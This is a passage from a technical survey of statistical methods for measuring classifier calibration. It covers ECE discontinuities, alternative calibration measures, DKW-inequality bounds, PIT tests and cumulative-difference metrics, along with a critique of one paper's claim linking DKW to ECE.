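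Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin. Both return a limited set of values, so the theorem need not apply to them. Gupta and colleagues prove a distribution-free guarantee for histogram binning.

### How a tiny change raises ECE from 0 to 3/8

True ECE can also change abruptly when the forecasts hardly change at all. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens in 75% of cases and a model always forecasts 0.75, so its true ECE is 0. Now suppose the model instead forecasts 0.749 whenever the event is going to happen and 0.751 whenever it is not. No forecast has moved by more than 0.001, but the real frequency is now 1 at a confidence of 0.749 and 0 at 0.751. The true ECE is

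0.75 × 0.251 + 0.25 × 0.751 = 0.376

With a shift of ε instead of 0.001, the true ECE is 3/8 + ε. As ε shrinks to 0, the ECE approaches 3/8, but at ε = 0 it is 0.

The difference matters to some users. Suppose someone acts whenever the forecast is at least 0.75, and loses 0.75 for each false alarm and 0.25 for each missed event. With the constant forecast, they always act and lose 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 on average. With the altered forecasts, they act only when the event will not happen, and lose 0.375 on average. If they knew the true frequency of the event at each altered forecast, they would lose nothing.

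Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, prove exactly when such jumps can occur. ECE is continuous at a model f if and only if

true ECE = E[ |E[Y | X] − f(X)| ]

The right-hand side is the average distance between the confidence and each input's own probability. It is larger than true ECE whenever a model gives the same confidence to some inputs with probabilities above it and others with probabilities below it, as in the earlier example of two groups at 0.7. An arbitrarily small change to the confidences can then separate these inputs, so their errors no longer cancel. A tiny change to a given model can therefore make its true ECE much higher, but not much lower.

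### Measures that change gradually

One response is to replace ECE with a measure that has no such jumps. Błasiok and others proposed the distance from calibration in 2023. As Rossellini and colleagues define it, this is the average change in a model's predictions needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated model:

dCE(f) = inf E[ |g(X) − f(X)| ], over all perfectly calibrated models g

Replacing each confidence with its real frequency produces a calibrated model, and the average change this requires is the true ECE. The distance from calibration is therefore never larger than the true ECE, and it can be much smaller because a different calibrated model may be closer. In the example with 0.749 and 0.751, the constant forecast of 0.75 is 0.001 away, so the distance is at most 0.001, while the true ECE is 0.376. Analysts can estimate the distance with an error of order 1/√n for any distribution.

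The weakness of this measure is that it is nearly zero for the very forecasts that misled the user who acts at 0.75. In 100 simulated decision problems, Rossellini and colleagues found that the distance from calibration had only a noisy relationship with the loss users could have avoided. It is more informative if the model's confidences are well separated. If any two distinct confidences differ by at least b, then

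true ECE ≤ (1 + 1/b) · dCE(f)

For a model that forecasts only multiples of 0.1, true ECE is at most 11 times the distance. When the confidences differ by only 0.002, the factor is 501, so a small distance gives only a loose upper bound on ECE.

Several other measures are also easier to estimate than ECE. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, set them out in a common formula:

calibration error over W = sup E[ w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ], over all functions w in a class W

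If W contains every function with values between −1 and 1, this is true ECE, as in Gopalan and Hu's formula. Such a function can be +1 at a confidence of 0.70311 and −1 at 0.70312, so on a finite sample without repeated confidences it can match the sign of every error Y − f(X). The estimate is then large even for a perfectly calibrated model. Restricting W prevents this.

The smooth calibration error allows only functions w that take values between −1 and 1 and satisfy |w(p) − w(q)| ≤ |p − q|. At 0.749 and 0.751, w can differ by at most 0.002, which gives a smooth calibration error of about 0.0009. The smooth calibration error is at most twice the distance from calibration and at least one eighth of the square of that distance. If W instead contains functions that equal 1 on one interval and 0 elsewhere, the largest absolute value is the cutoff calibration error. Analysts can also estimate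 this error, and it does protect people who act when a prediction is above a threshold.

Kernel calibration errors choose W so that the supremum has a closed form. For two independent cases (X, Y) and (X′, Y′),

(kernel calibration error)² = E[ (Y − f(X)) · k(f(X), f(X′)) · (Y′ − f(X′)) ]

The kernel k measures how similar two confidences are. It is typically largest when they are equal and falls as they move apart. An analyst can multiply k by the errors of the two predictions and average this product over pairs, without using bins. Pairs with similar confidences and errors in the same direction raise the average. But the result depends on the choice of kernel, and it is harder to interpret than ECE because it is not an average gap in probability.

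Smooth ECE and the smooth calibration error are different measures. Smooth ECE estimates the gaps by kernel smoothing instead of binning and selects the amount of smoothing automatically. Berta and colleagues note that it has its own reliability diagram and is consistent with the distance from calibration. But like the other measures here, it does not give an upper bound on true ECE.

### Assuming a well-behaved calibration curve

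To bound true ECE, analysts have to assume something about the calibration curve η(p) = E[Y | f(X) = p]. Ciosek and colleagues assume a limit V on its total variation, which is the sum of all its rises and falls as p goes from 0 to 1. In the population with the written list, the total variation has no limit. If the curve never falls, its total variation is at most 1, because η stays between 0 and 1.

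They compute their bound as follows.

1. Split the held-out data in two.
2. Sort the first part by confidence and fit a step function η̂ to its outcomes, minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the function's total variation.
3. On the second part, compute the average distance between f(X) and η̂(f(X)).
4. Add an allowance for sampling error in this average, and another for the possible distance between η̂ and the real curve η, which depends on V.

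The total is an upper bound on true ECE that holds with a stated probability at any sample size, whether the confidences are discrete, continuous or a mixture. But the allowances shrink roughly as n^(−1/4), so halving them takes about 16 times as much data.

Ciosek and colleagues argue that assuming V = 1 is often reasonable, since classifiers learn to give higher scores to cases where the event is more likely. But they acknowledge that the bound then depends on an assumption about the classifier that no finite dataset can verify.

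They propose that analysts who don't accept this assumption modify the classifier so that its calibration curve has to be smooth. The modified classifier replaces each confidence s with a random value s′ near it, drawn with a density proportional to sech((s − s′)/h), a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on h. The new calibration curve has a slope of at most 1/(2h) and a second derivative of at most 3/(2h²), whatever the original curve looked like. With h = 1/64, the slope is at most 32. On two text-classification tasks and one image-classification task, noise of this size had almost no effect on how well the scores ranked positive cases above negative ones.

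The allowances now shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving them takes eight times as much data. Even so, Ciosek and colleagues needed about 10 million examples, far more than most test sets contain, to bound the calibration error to within about 0.02.

The bound also applies only to the modified classifier. Adding noise with h = 1/64 to the forecasts of 0.749 and 0.751 makes them almost indistinguishable and lowers the true ECE from 0.376 to about 0.03. A bound showing that the noisy model is well calibrated would be correct, but the original forecasts would still have a true ECE of 0.376.

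Isotonic reliability diagrams rely more heavily on the assumption that the calibration curve never falls. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed them, under the name CORP, as an alternative to the unstable binned diagrams described earlier. The method starts with each prediction in its own bin, in order of confidence, and merges two adjacent bins whenever the first has a higher observed frequency than the second. If the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third bins merge, giving fitted frequencies of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The data determine the bins, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same diagram. The method also measures miscalibration, as the reduction in the Brier score when the fitted frequencies replace the original confidences.

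If the real curve falls anywhere, isotonic regression understates the calibration error. In the earlier example, where predictions of 0.82 came true more often than predictions of 0.88, it assigns both a frequency of 0.85. This lowers the Brier score by only 0.0081, although the true squared calibration error is 0.15² = 0.0225.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, assume smoothness instead. They require the signed calibration error g(p) = η(p) − p to satisfy |g(p) − g(q)| ≤ L|p − q|^s for some constant L and some s between 0 and 1. For a single probability per case, such as the confidence in the top answer, their estimator of the squared calibration error is

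T = (1/n) Σₖ [1/(nₖ − 1)] · Σ uᵢuⱼ, over all pairs i ≠ j in bin k

where uᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the error of one prediction. Squaring a bin's average error in the usual way would also include each uᵢ², which is positive even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Leaving out these terms removes that source of upward bias.

The distribution of T differs between calibrated and miscalibrated models, so the method adjusts the interval near zero and includes zero when T is small enough. The number of bins must grow faster than n^(1/4) when s = 1, but more slowly than the sample size n. Under these conditions, the probability that a 95% interval contains the true squared error approaches 95% as n grows, but may differ at any given n. Sun and colleagues also found that the bootstrap, a common way to put error bars on ECE by resampling the data, often gives intervals that miss the true value too frequently,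 especially when the calibration error is small.

They suggest that if the interval includes zero, a developer can argue that the data do not distinguish the model from a calibrated one. This argument is weaker than showing the model is calibrated, and it depends on the smoothness assumption, since rapid swings in the real frequency could cancel within every bin.

### Lower bounds that need no smoothness

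Lower bounds on true calibration error are easier to obtain. Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, needs neither bins nor any other setting. It uses the fact that if Y and Y′ are two independent outcomes at the same confidence, then

squared calibration error = E[ (Y − f(X)) · (Y′ − f(X)) ]

The random parts of the two errors are independent and average out, leaving the square of the systematic error. Since two outcomes at exactly the same confidence are rarely available, the estimator sorts the predictions by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

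rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢ₊₁, for i from 1 to n − 1

If the model is perfectly calibrated, this estimate is zero on average, so it has no noise floor. For any model, its average is never above the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (1 + V)/n, where V is the total variation of the signed error g and n is the number of predictions. If the calibration curve never falls, V is at most 2, so with 1,000 predictions the shortfall is at most 0.003.

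Random variation is a bigger problem. Without assumptions, the guarantee is that the estimate from 10,000 predictions lies within about 0.031 of its average with 95% probability. An estimate below 0.031 therefore does not establish that the model has any calibration error, and a squared error of 0.031 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.175. Chatterjee and Barber also provide tests designed to detect departures from perfect calibration.

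V-ECE, an estimator from Berta and colleagues, can measure the absolute calibration error. It treats the problem as recalibration. If adjusting a model's confidences improves its predictions on new data, the original confidences must have been miscalibrated.

1. Divide the test data into five parts.
2. On four of them, fit a function ĝ that recalibrates the model's confidences.
3. For each prediction in the fifth part, set sᵢ = +1 if ĝ raises the confidence, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.
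4. Compute the average of sᵢ · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the five results.

On average, a prediction adds its calibration gap to the estimate when the sign is correct and subtracts it when the sign is wrong. The estimate therefore cannot exceed the true ECE on average, as long as ĝ comes from separate data. The size of ĝ's adjustments doesn't matter. For the model with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88, any ĝ that raises the first and lowers the second gives the correct ECE of 0.15 on average, even if its adjustments are far too small.

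Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 binary classifiers. So that they would know the true ECE, they drew new outcomes from calibration curves that a separate model had learned from real data. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true ECE. Depending on the recalibration function, V-ECE was above the true value in 13% to 34% of trials because of sampling noise. Most methods that fitted a curve and measured the error on the same data gave estimates that were too high in 69% to 98% of trials. But the test probably included few of the irregular curves on which every estimator fails, because a model had learned all the curves it used.

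In the population with the written list, neighbouring outcomes are unrelated and no recalibration function can learn which confidences to raise, so both rankECE and V-ECE would be close to zero on average, although the true ECE is about 0.5. With enough data, these metrics can show that a model is miscalibrated, but a low value does not show that it is well calibrated.

### Does the discontinuity matter in practice?

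Chidambaram and colleagues accept that ECE is discontinuous but argue that this matters little for typical networks, because randomness in the data and in training keeps models away from the discontinuities. They prove that if there are only finitely many possible inputs, ECE can jump only at models that give at least two inputs exactly the same confidence. A model with randomly perturbed confidences would almost never do this.

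They also show that this reassurance does not extend to continuous inputs. In their example, a model's confidence is its first input feature, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a second feature determines the outcome. The model is perfectly calibrated and never repeats a confidence. A tiny change to the confidence can encode the second feature in its later digits. The outcome's true frequency at each confidence is then 0 or 1, and the true ECE rises from 0 to about 1/3.

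To check whether such cases affect real classifiers, they defined logit-smoothed ECE. This adds random noise ξ to the model's logit h(X), the number it converts into a probability, before computing the calibration error:

LS-ECE = E[ |E[Y | S] − S| ], where S = ρ(h(X) + ξ)

Here ρ is the function that converts logits into probabilities. Logit-smoothed ECE changes continuously with the model for any data distribution, and analysts can estimate it. On three standard image-classification benchmarks, it was nearly identical to binned ECE for pretrained networks.

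This suggests that the reported ECE values for such networks are not fragile. It is weaker evidence about true ECE, because binning and adding noise both average over nearby confidences. If the real frequency varied rapidly with confidence within every bin, both numbers could be low and agree while the true ECE was high.

The way networks are trained is a better reason to doubt that they behave this way. Training usually minimises a loss that barely changes when a confidence moves by 0.001, so encoding the outcome in the later digits would hardly lower it. A fairly regular calibration curve is therefore plausible for an ordinary network, but this is an assumption about training that a test set cannot confirm.

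## What the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds

No method can estimate true ECE reliably for every population, but the distribution of a model's confidences can be estimated reliably for any population. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality of 1956 implies that, with 1,000 independent predictions, an analyst can estimate the share of confidences at or below each threshold to within about 0.043, for all thresholds at once, with 95% probability. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (Thompson, 2025) describes ECE as a coarse version of what this inequality controls. Whether that description is right depends on what the inequality compares.

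### The inequality

The cumulative distribution function of a real variable Z gives the probability that Z is at most z, for every z:

F(z) = P(Z ≤ z)

If Z is a model's confidence, F(0.8) is the share of all its predictions with confidence 0.8 or less. The empirical version, Fₙ(z), is the share of n observed values at or below z. For the four confidences 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, Fₙ is 0 below 0.3 and rises to 0.25 at 0.3, to 0.75 at 0.6 and to 1 at 0.9.

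The DKW inequality limits the largest vertical distance between the two curves:

P( sup |Fₙ(z) − F(z)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The supremum (sup) is over all values of z. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956), in *Asymptotic Minimax Character of the Sample Distribution Function*, proved the inequality with an unspecified constant in place of the 2. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that 2 works for every n and ε, and that no smaller constant does. Le Boudec (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality*, describes Massart's proof as very long and technical and gives a simpler one.

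Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of a band around Fₙ:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 95%, the whole curve F lies within this band. The half-width is about 0.136 for n = 100, 0.043 for n = 1,000 and 0.0136 for n = 10,000, so halving it takes four times as much data.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives the same ε for a single threshold chosen in advance, so the DKW band is no wider than a Hoeffding interval even though it covers every threshold at once. But the band is equally wide everywhere, while sampling error is smaller near the ends of the distribution. With 1,000 draws, an ordinary 95% interval for one threshold is about ±0.031 at the median and ±0.006 where F is 0.01, while the DKW band is ±0.043 at both. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*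 (2024) includes a local version of the bound that is tighter in the tails.

### Why the shape of the distribution doesn't matter

Lecture notes from MIT, *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012), show how to reduce every distribution to the uniform one.

1. Draw n values uniformly between 0 and 1. Convert each value u into the smallest z for which F(z) ≥ u. The converted values have the distribution F.
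2. A converted value is at most z exactly when u ≤ F(z). So Fₙ(z) is the share of the uniform draws that are at most F(z).
3. The error at z therefore equals the error of the uniform sample at the point t = F(z).

Changing F stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis, which doesn't change the vertical distance between the curves. If F is continuous, it takes every value t between 0 and 1, and the largest error has the same probability distribution for all such F. If many predictions share a confidence, F jumps over some values of t, and the largest error can only be smaller, so the bound is still valid but wider than necessary.

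The draws must be independent. If a test set of 1,000 predictions contains ten identical records for each of 100 patients, it has only as much information as 100 independent draws, so the right half-width is 0.136, not 0.043. Other kinds of dependence require new proofs. *A data-dependent DKW inequality for regenerative Markov chains* (2026) handles data in which each value depends on the one before. Its proof divides the data into groups, applies the classical inequality within each, and adds an allowance for errors in the estimated group sizes.

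The draws should also come from one fixed population. For independent draws from different distributions, *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) bounds how far the empirical curve is likely to be from the average of those distributions. This bound has an extra factor of e ≈ 2.718, which widens the band for 1,000 draws only slightly, from 0.043 to 0.048. But if a hospital later uses the model on sicker patients, the band still describes the earlier patients.

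Finally, the inequality covers one variable, which the analyst must choose before looking at the data. An analyst comparing 20 models on the same 1,000 cases can split the 5% failure probability equally among them so that all 20 bands hold simultaneously, but this increases each half-width to 0.058.

### Confidences without outcomes

Suppose a model always gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right half the time. Every sampled confidence is 0.9, so Fₙ equals F even with one observation. The deviation that DKW bounds is zero, but the ECE is |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4.

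The inequality doesn't bound this error because it only compares a sample of confidences with the population of confidences, and doesn't involve the outcome Y. Estimating the distribution of outcomes as well would not be enough, because calibration depends on which confidences go with which outcomes. Suppose two models each give confidences of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often. With the first model, the event happens at the stated rates. With the second, it happens 80% of the time at 0.2 and 20% of the time at 0.8. Both models have the same distribution of confidences, and the event happens half the time overall in both cases, but the true ECE is 0 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

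DKW limits the error in a bin's estimated mass. The share of predictions between a and b is F(b) − F(a), and each term is off by at most ε, so the share is off by at most 2ε. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the same step to bound errors in the estimated probability of each possible next state. With 10,000 predictions, the analyst knows the mass of every bin to within about 0.027, but this does not bound the error in the estimated accuracy inside the bin.

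To learn about forecast quality from DKW, an analyst has to apply it to a variable that depends on the outcome.

### Forecasts of a real number

Some forecasters predict a number and state a whole probability distribution for it. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's highest temperature is a normal distribution with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the temperature reaches 22°C. The forecast probability of 22°C or less was 0.84. This is the probability integral transform (PIT) of the observation:

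PIT = G(T)

where G is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast and T is the observed number.

If the forecast distributions are correct, the observation falls below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. The PIT values are then uniform between 0 and 1. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) calls a forecaster with uniform PIT values "probabilistically calibrated" and traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Dawid.

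Here the analyst knows that the distribution should be F(u) = u. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest distance between Fₙ(u) and u, and rejects calibration if this exceeds a critical value, which can be the DKW half-width. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) proves that the measured distance from any fixed reference distribution differs from the true distance by at most ε, with the same probability as in the DKW inequality, so a small measured distance limits how large the true one can be.

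Suppose a forecaster's distributions have the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.75 when the real one is 1. About 22% of observations then fall outside the forecaster's 90% intervals, and the true distance of the PIT values from uniform is 0.069. With 1,000 forecasts, the measured distance could plausibly be as low as 0.026, which is below the critical value of 0.043. With about 1,550 forecasts or more, the test detects the error with at least 95% probability.

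Most analysts look at a histogram of the PIT values. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), for example, compares such histograms for forecasts of three different widths, using 10,000 simulated observations. A DKW band adds a rule for which departures from uniformity could be noise. *Chronos* (2026), which estimates the ages of stars from their lithium content, draws these bands around the PIT curve. It uses them as a criterion for calibration when predicting observable quantities in held-out data, but only as a check of internal consistency for one age estimate that relies on reweighting the data.

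*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses the test to replace separate checks, such as whether the 50% intervals contain half the observations and the 90% intervals contain 90%. It first "folds" the PIT values by taking twice their distance from 0.5. The share of folded values up to 0.9 is then the share of observations inside the central 90% intervals, so a single test covers every level. But folding discards the direction of the error. If every observation lies above the forecast median, with PIT values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the folded values are uniform and the forecaster passes.

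*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) combines the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with others, including the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to departures near 0 and 1 and so is more sensitive to errors in the tails. The paper also tests whether successive PIT values are independent, since a forecaster can have uniform values overall and still miss in the same direction for days in a row.

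Uniformity of PIT values is an average property of all the forecasts. It does not establish that individual forecasts are calibrated given what the forecaster knew, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. In an example from *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), one forecaster states the long-run average distribution of the weather every day and another makes ideal use of current information, yet both have uniform PIT values. The first forecaster is the real-valued counterpart of a model that always forecasts the base rate. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) recommends proper scoring rules to tell such forecasters apart.

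The probability integral transform (PIT) does not apply directly to classifiers. If a model gives a yes-or-no event a probability p, the PIT is 1 when the event happens and 1 − p when it doesn't. These values are not uniformly distributed even for a perfectly calibrated model, unless the analyst adds randomness to spread them out.

### The distribution of a loss

DKW also applies to any loss that assigns one number to each case, such as the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose 96% of 1,000 independent test cases have a loss of at most 10. Then, with 95% confidence, at least 91.7% of the population also has a loss of at most 10. The analyst may choose the threshold of 10 after seeing the data because the band covers all thresholds at once.

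*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses bounds of this kind, with DKW as one option, to select predictors that rarely have large losses. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses such bounds to analyse systems from simulated runs. Both papers bound quantiles of the loss and its conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases.

The second of these shows how weak DKW can be for rare events. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and all 1,000 test cases have a loss of 0. The band still allows 4.3% of the population to have a loss of 1. These would make up 86% of the worst 5% of cases, so the upper bound on the average loss in that group is 0.86. With 10,000 test cases, the bound is 0.27.

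A bound on the overall loss distribution also doesn't show which cases have the large losses. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026) show in *ReCIRC* how much this can matter for conformal risk control, a related distribution-free method that keeps the average loss below a target. When they applied it to software that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images, with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels on average, the software missed 39% in the worst group of images. Their own method, which estimates how the risk varies from image to image, reduced this to 11%, but its distribution-free guarantee still covers only the overall average. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) note in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* that useful distribution-free methods cannot provide guarantees for every input.

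Knowing a model's full loss distribution is not enough to tell whether the model is calibrated. Suppose the loss is |Y − f(X)| and two models each give confidences of 0.8 and 0.2 equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, the event happens every time the confidence is 0.8 and 40% of the time when it is 0.2. Both models have a loss of 0.2 in 80% of cases and 0.8 in the other 20%, but the second has a true ECE of 0.2.

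### Thompson's claims about DKW and ECE

Thompson studies how much data vision-language models, which link images to text, need for reliable use in medicine. Thompson warns that a model with a low ECE may still be dangerously wrong about rare conditions or at extreme confidences, and the examples constructed earlier support this.

Thompson then claims that ECE is "a coarse, binned approximation to the same distributional mismatch" that DKW controls. According to Thompson, DKW guarantees with high probability that no bin or finer subdivision of the probability range has a large error, and a small DKW deviation implies a small ECE, up to the width of the bins.

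None of these claims follows from the inequality as Thompson states it, which concerns the distribution of one random variable. The model that always gives 0.9 disproves the last claim, since its DKW deviation is 0 and its ECE is 0.4. The allowance for bin width does not help, because the gap is 0.4 in any bin that contains 0.9, however narrow. The first claim fails for the same reason, since ECE measures the mismatch between confidences and outcomes, while DKW bounds the mismatch between a sample and its population. Thompson is right that a low ECE does not imply a small DKW deviation, but this too has little to do with calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model with varied confidences will show a large deviation if the test set has only ten cases.

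The claim about bins is closer to the truth if the analyst chooses a variable that includes the outcome, such as the PIT value. The errors Y − f(X) lead to a similar bound over intervals of confidence. Even then, a bound that holds at every threshold does not bound the error inside every small region. Suppose a forecaster of river levels has 10,000 PIT values that match the uniform distribution almost perfectly. The true distribution may still differ by 0.0136 at any point. Levels in the lowest 0.1% of the forecast distribution could then occur about 1.5% of the time, or fifteen times as often as forecast, which is the kind of failure Thompson warns about. The same holds for extreme floods at the other end.

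Thompson acknowledges part of the problem, noting that DKW covers a single random variable, whereas a classifier involves a different conditional distribution for each input, subgroup or confidence level. The paper's own theorems therefore use other tools and stronger assumptions. They concern classifiers obtained from one vision-language model by changing the text prompts that describe the diseases. They assume that the evaluation measure is Lipschitz in the prompt, meaning that a small change in the prompt's numerical representation changes the measure by at most a proportionate amount, and that these representations lie in a space of low dimension d. The proof covers this space with finitely many small balls, bounds the sampling error at one prompt in each, and uses the Lipschitz assumption to extend the bound to the other prompts.

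For N diseases, error ε and failure probability δ, the required number of examples is

n ≥ c · [ (N·d/ε²) · log(L/ε) + (1/ε²) · log(1/δ) ]

where L is the Lipschitz constant and c is an unspecified constant. With 20 diseases, d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the factor N·d/ε² alone is 80,000. Thompson suggests that medical datasets of 100,000 to 200,000 images can be large enough under suitable assumptions, but without a value for c the formula shows how the requirement grows, not whether a particular dataset meets it. The paper also includes a remark that extends the intuition behind DKW to low-dimensional models, which Thompson labels heuristic.

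These theorems bound the difference between an average over the test data and the same average over the population, uniformly over prompts. Ordinary calibration bins do not satisfy the Lipschitz assumption, because a tiny change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin, so Thompson proposes smoothing the bin edges. But a smoothed calibration error is still an average over patients, so even if it is estimated accurately for every prompt, it can be small when the error in a rare group is large.

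## Calibration measures that hold over every interval of confidence

An analyst can avoid choosing bins by considering every interval of confidence, such as 0.2 to 0.35 or everything above 0.85. For each interval, the analyst adds up the errors Y − f(X) of the predictions in it and divides the sum by the number of all predictions. The largest absolute value among the results is the calibration error. Unlike true ECE, it can be estimated reliably for any population, and applying the DKW inequality twice is enough to bound the estimation error.

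### Cumulative differences

Sort the n predictions by confidence, lowest first, and write fᵢ for the i-th confidence and yᵢ for its outcome. The cumulative differences are

Cₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ), for i from 1 to k

with C₀ = 0. The analyst plots Cₖ against k/n, the share of predictions included so far. Each prediction moves the curve up by (1 − fᵢ)/n if the event happens and down by fᵢ/n if it doesn't. The slope between any two points on the curve is therefore the accuracy of the predictions between them minus their mean confidence. The curve falls where the model is overconfident, rises where it is underconfident and stays roughly flat where it is calibrated.

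The 1,000 predictions used earlier to compute a binned ECE of 0.04 give the following curve.

| Predictions, by confidence | Slope | Share of predictions | Change in Cₖ | Cₖ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 100 | −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Next 200 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Next 300 | +0.05 | 0.3 | +0.015 | +0.010 |
| Highest 400 | −0.05 | 0.4 | −0.020 | −0.010 |

The height of the curve over a group doesn't show whether that group is calibrated. The second group is calibrated, but the curve starts and ends at −0.005 there because of errors in the first group. Errors at lower scores shift the rest of the curve up or down but leave its slope unchanged (Tygert, 2021, *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*). Tygert designed these plots to compare one group's outcomes with those of everyone who has similar scores. To check calibration instead, the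 analyst replaces everyone's average outcome at a given score with the score itself.

Because the horizontal axis shows the share of predictions, common confidences take up more of it than rare ones. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* plots the curve for an image classifier on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The curve is nearly flat over the third of the images with a confidence of at least 0.97, so the classifier is well calibrated there. On a reliability diagram, the same third of the data takes up only the last 3% of the axis.

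Rare errors are easy to overlook on the cumulative plot because they take up little of it. In the first constructed example, 100 of 10,000 predictions had confidence 0.99, but only 60 of them came true. If these are the highest confidences, the curve has a slope of −0.39 over the last 1% of the axis, so it drops by only 0.0039.

### The maximum and the range

Two numbers summarise the curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov calibration metric is its greatest distance from zero, and the Kuiper metric is its range:

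Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric = maxₖ |Cₖ|

Kuiper metric = maxₖ Cₖ − minₖ Cₖ

The difference Cₖ − Cⱼ is the total error of the predictions from j + 1 to k, divided by n. It is largest between the lowest and highest points of the curve, so the range is the largest such error over any run of consecutive predictions. The maximum covers only runs that start with the lowest-confidence prediction. In the table, the maximum is 0.010 and the range is 0.020. The range comes from the 400 predictions with the highest confidence. Within each group, the curve may move a little further than the table shows. The range is always at least as large as the maximum and at most twice as large.

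Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive range on finite data. The scale of this noise is

σ = (1/n) √( Σᵢ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) )

which is at most 1/(2√n). Tygert (2023), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, shows how to test whether an observed value is too large to be chance. As n grows, the curve of a calibrated model, divided by σ, comes to resemble Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The range of Brownian motion over one unit of time averages 1.60, and Tygert's formula implies that it exceeds 2.5 about 5% of the time. With 10,000 predictions, σ is at most 0.005, so a range above 0.0125 is evidence of miscalibration at the usual 5% level.

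This test can miss rare errors. If the other 9,900 predictions in the example are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 0.99, σ is about 0.0041, and chance alone would produce an average range of about 0.0065. The drop of 0.0039 at the end is smaller than that, so the test will often fail to detect it. But an analyst looking only at the 100 predictions would see 40 failures where the model predicted one, a difference that could hardly be due to chance.

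A very large sample has the opposite problem, because even a modest error becomes highly significant. For the ImageNet classifier, the range is 0.033, about 112 times σ. The ratio shows that the miscalibration is real, but the range measures its size.

### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues define the population version of the range, which they call the cutoff calibration error:

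cutoff calibration error = sup |E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I}]|, over all intervals I

Measuring calibration over intervals is useful because many decisions depend on whether a probability passes a threshold. A doctor may need to know whether a patient's risk is above the 80% at which a protocol requires immediate treatment, but rarely needs to distinguish a 73% risk from a 74% risk.

The range of the cumulative differences is the sample version of this error if no two predictions share a confidence. When several do, any interval contains either all of them or none, so the analyst should record Cₖ only after the last prediction in each tied group. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* instead puts tied predictions in random order, which can make the range larger. For a model that always gives 0.5 and is right half the time, the sample cutoff error is zero, but the range of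 a randomly ordered curve is above zero.

### A bound from two uses of DKW

The distribution of confidences alone says nothing about calibration, but the signed error on an interval depends only on the distributions of two variables. One is the confidence f(X), with cumulative distribution function F. The other, U, equals f(X) when Y = 1 and 2 when Y = 0. Its distribution function H gives the probability that the event happens and the confidence is at most z:

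H(z) = P(Y = 1 and f(X) ≤ z), for z between 0 and 1

The value 2, or any other number above 1, keeps the cases with Y = 0 out of this range. The derivation for n independent predictions follows.

1. Apply DKW to f(X) and to U, allowing each a failure probability of δ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, both sample curves are then within ε of the true ones everywhere, where ε = √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ).
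2. Take any interval a < f(X) ≤ b and split its signed error into E[Y · 1{a < f(X) ≤ b}] and E[f(X) · 1{a < f(X) ≤ b}], which is subtracted from it.
3. The first part equals H(b) − H(a). Each term is off by at most ε in the sample, so this part is off by at most 2ε.
4. Integrating by parts turns the second part into b·F(b) − a·F(a) − ∫F(z)dz, with the integral running from a to b. In the sample, these three terms are off by at most bε, aε and (b − a)ε, which add up to 2bε. Since b is at most 1, this part is off by at most 2ε.
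5. The signed error in the sample therefore differs from the population value by at most 4ε.

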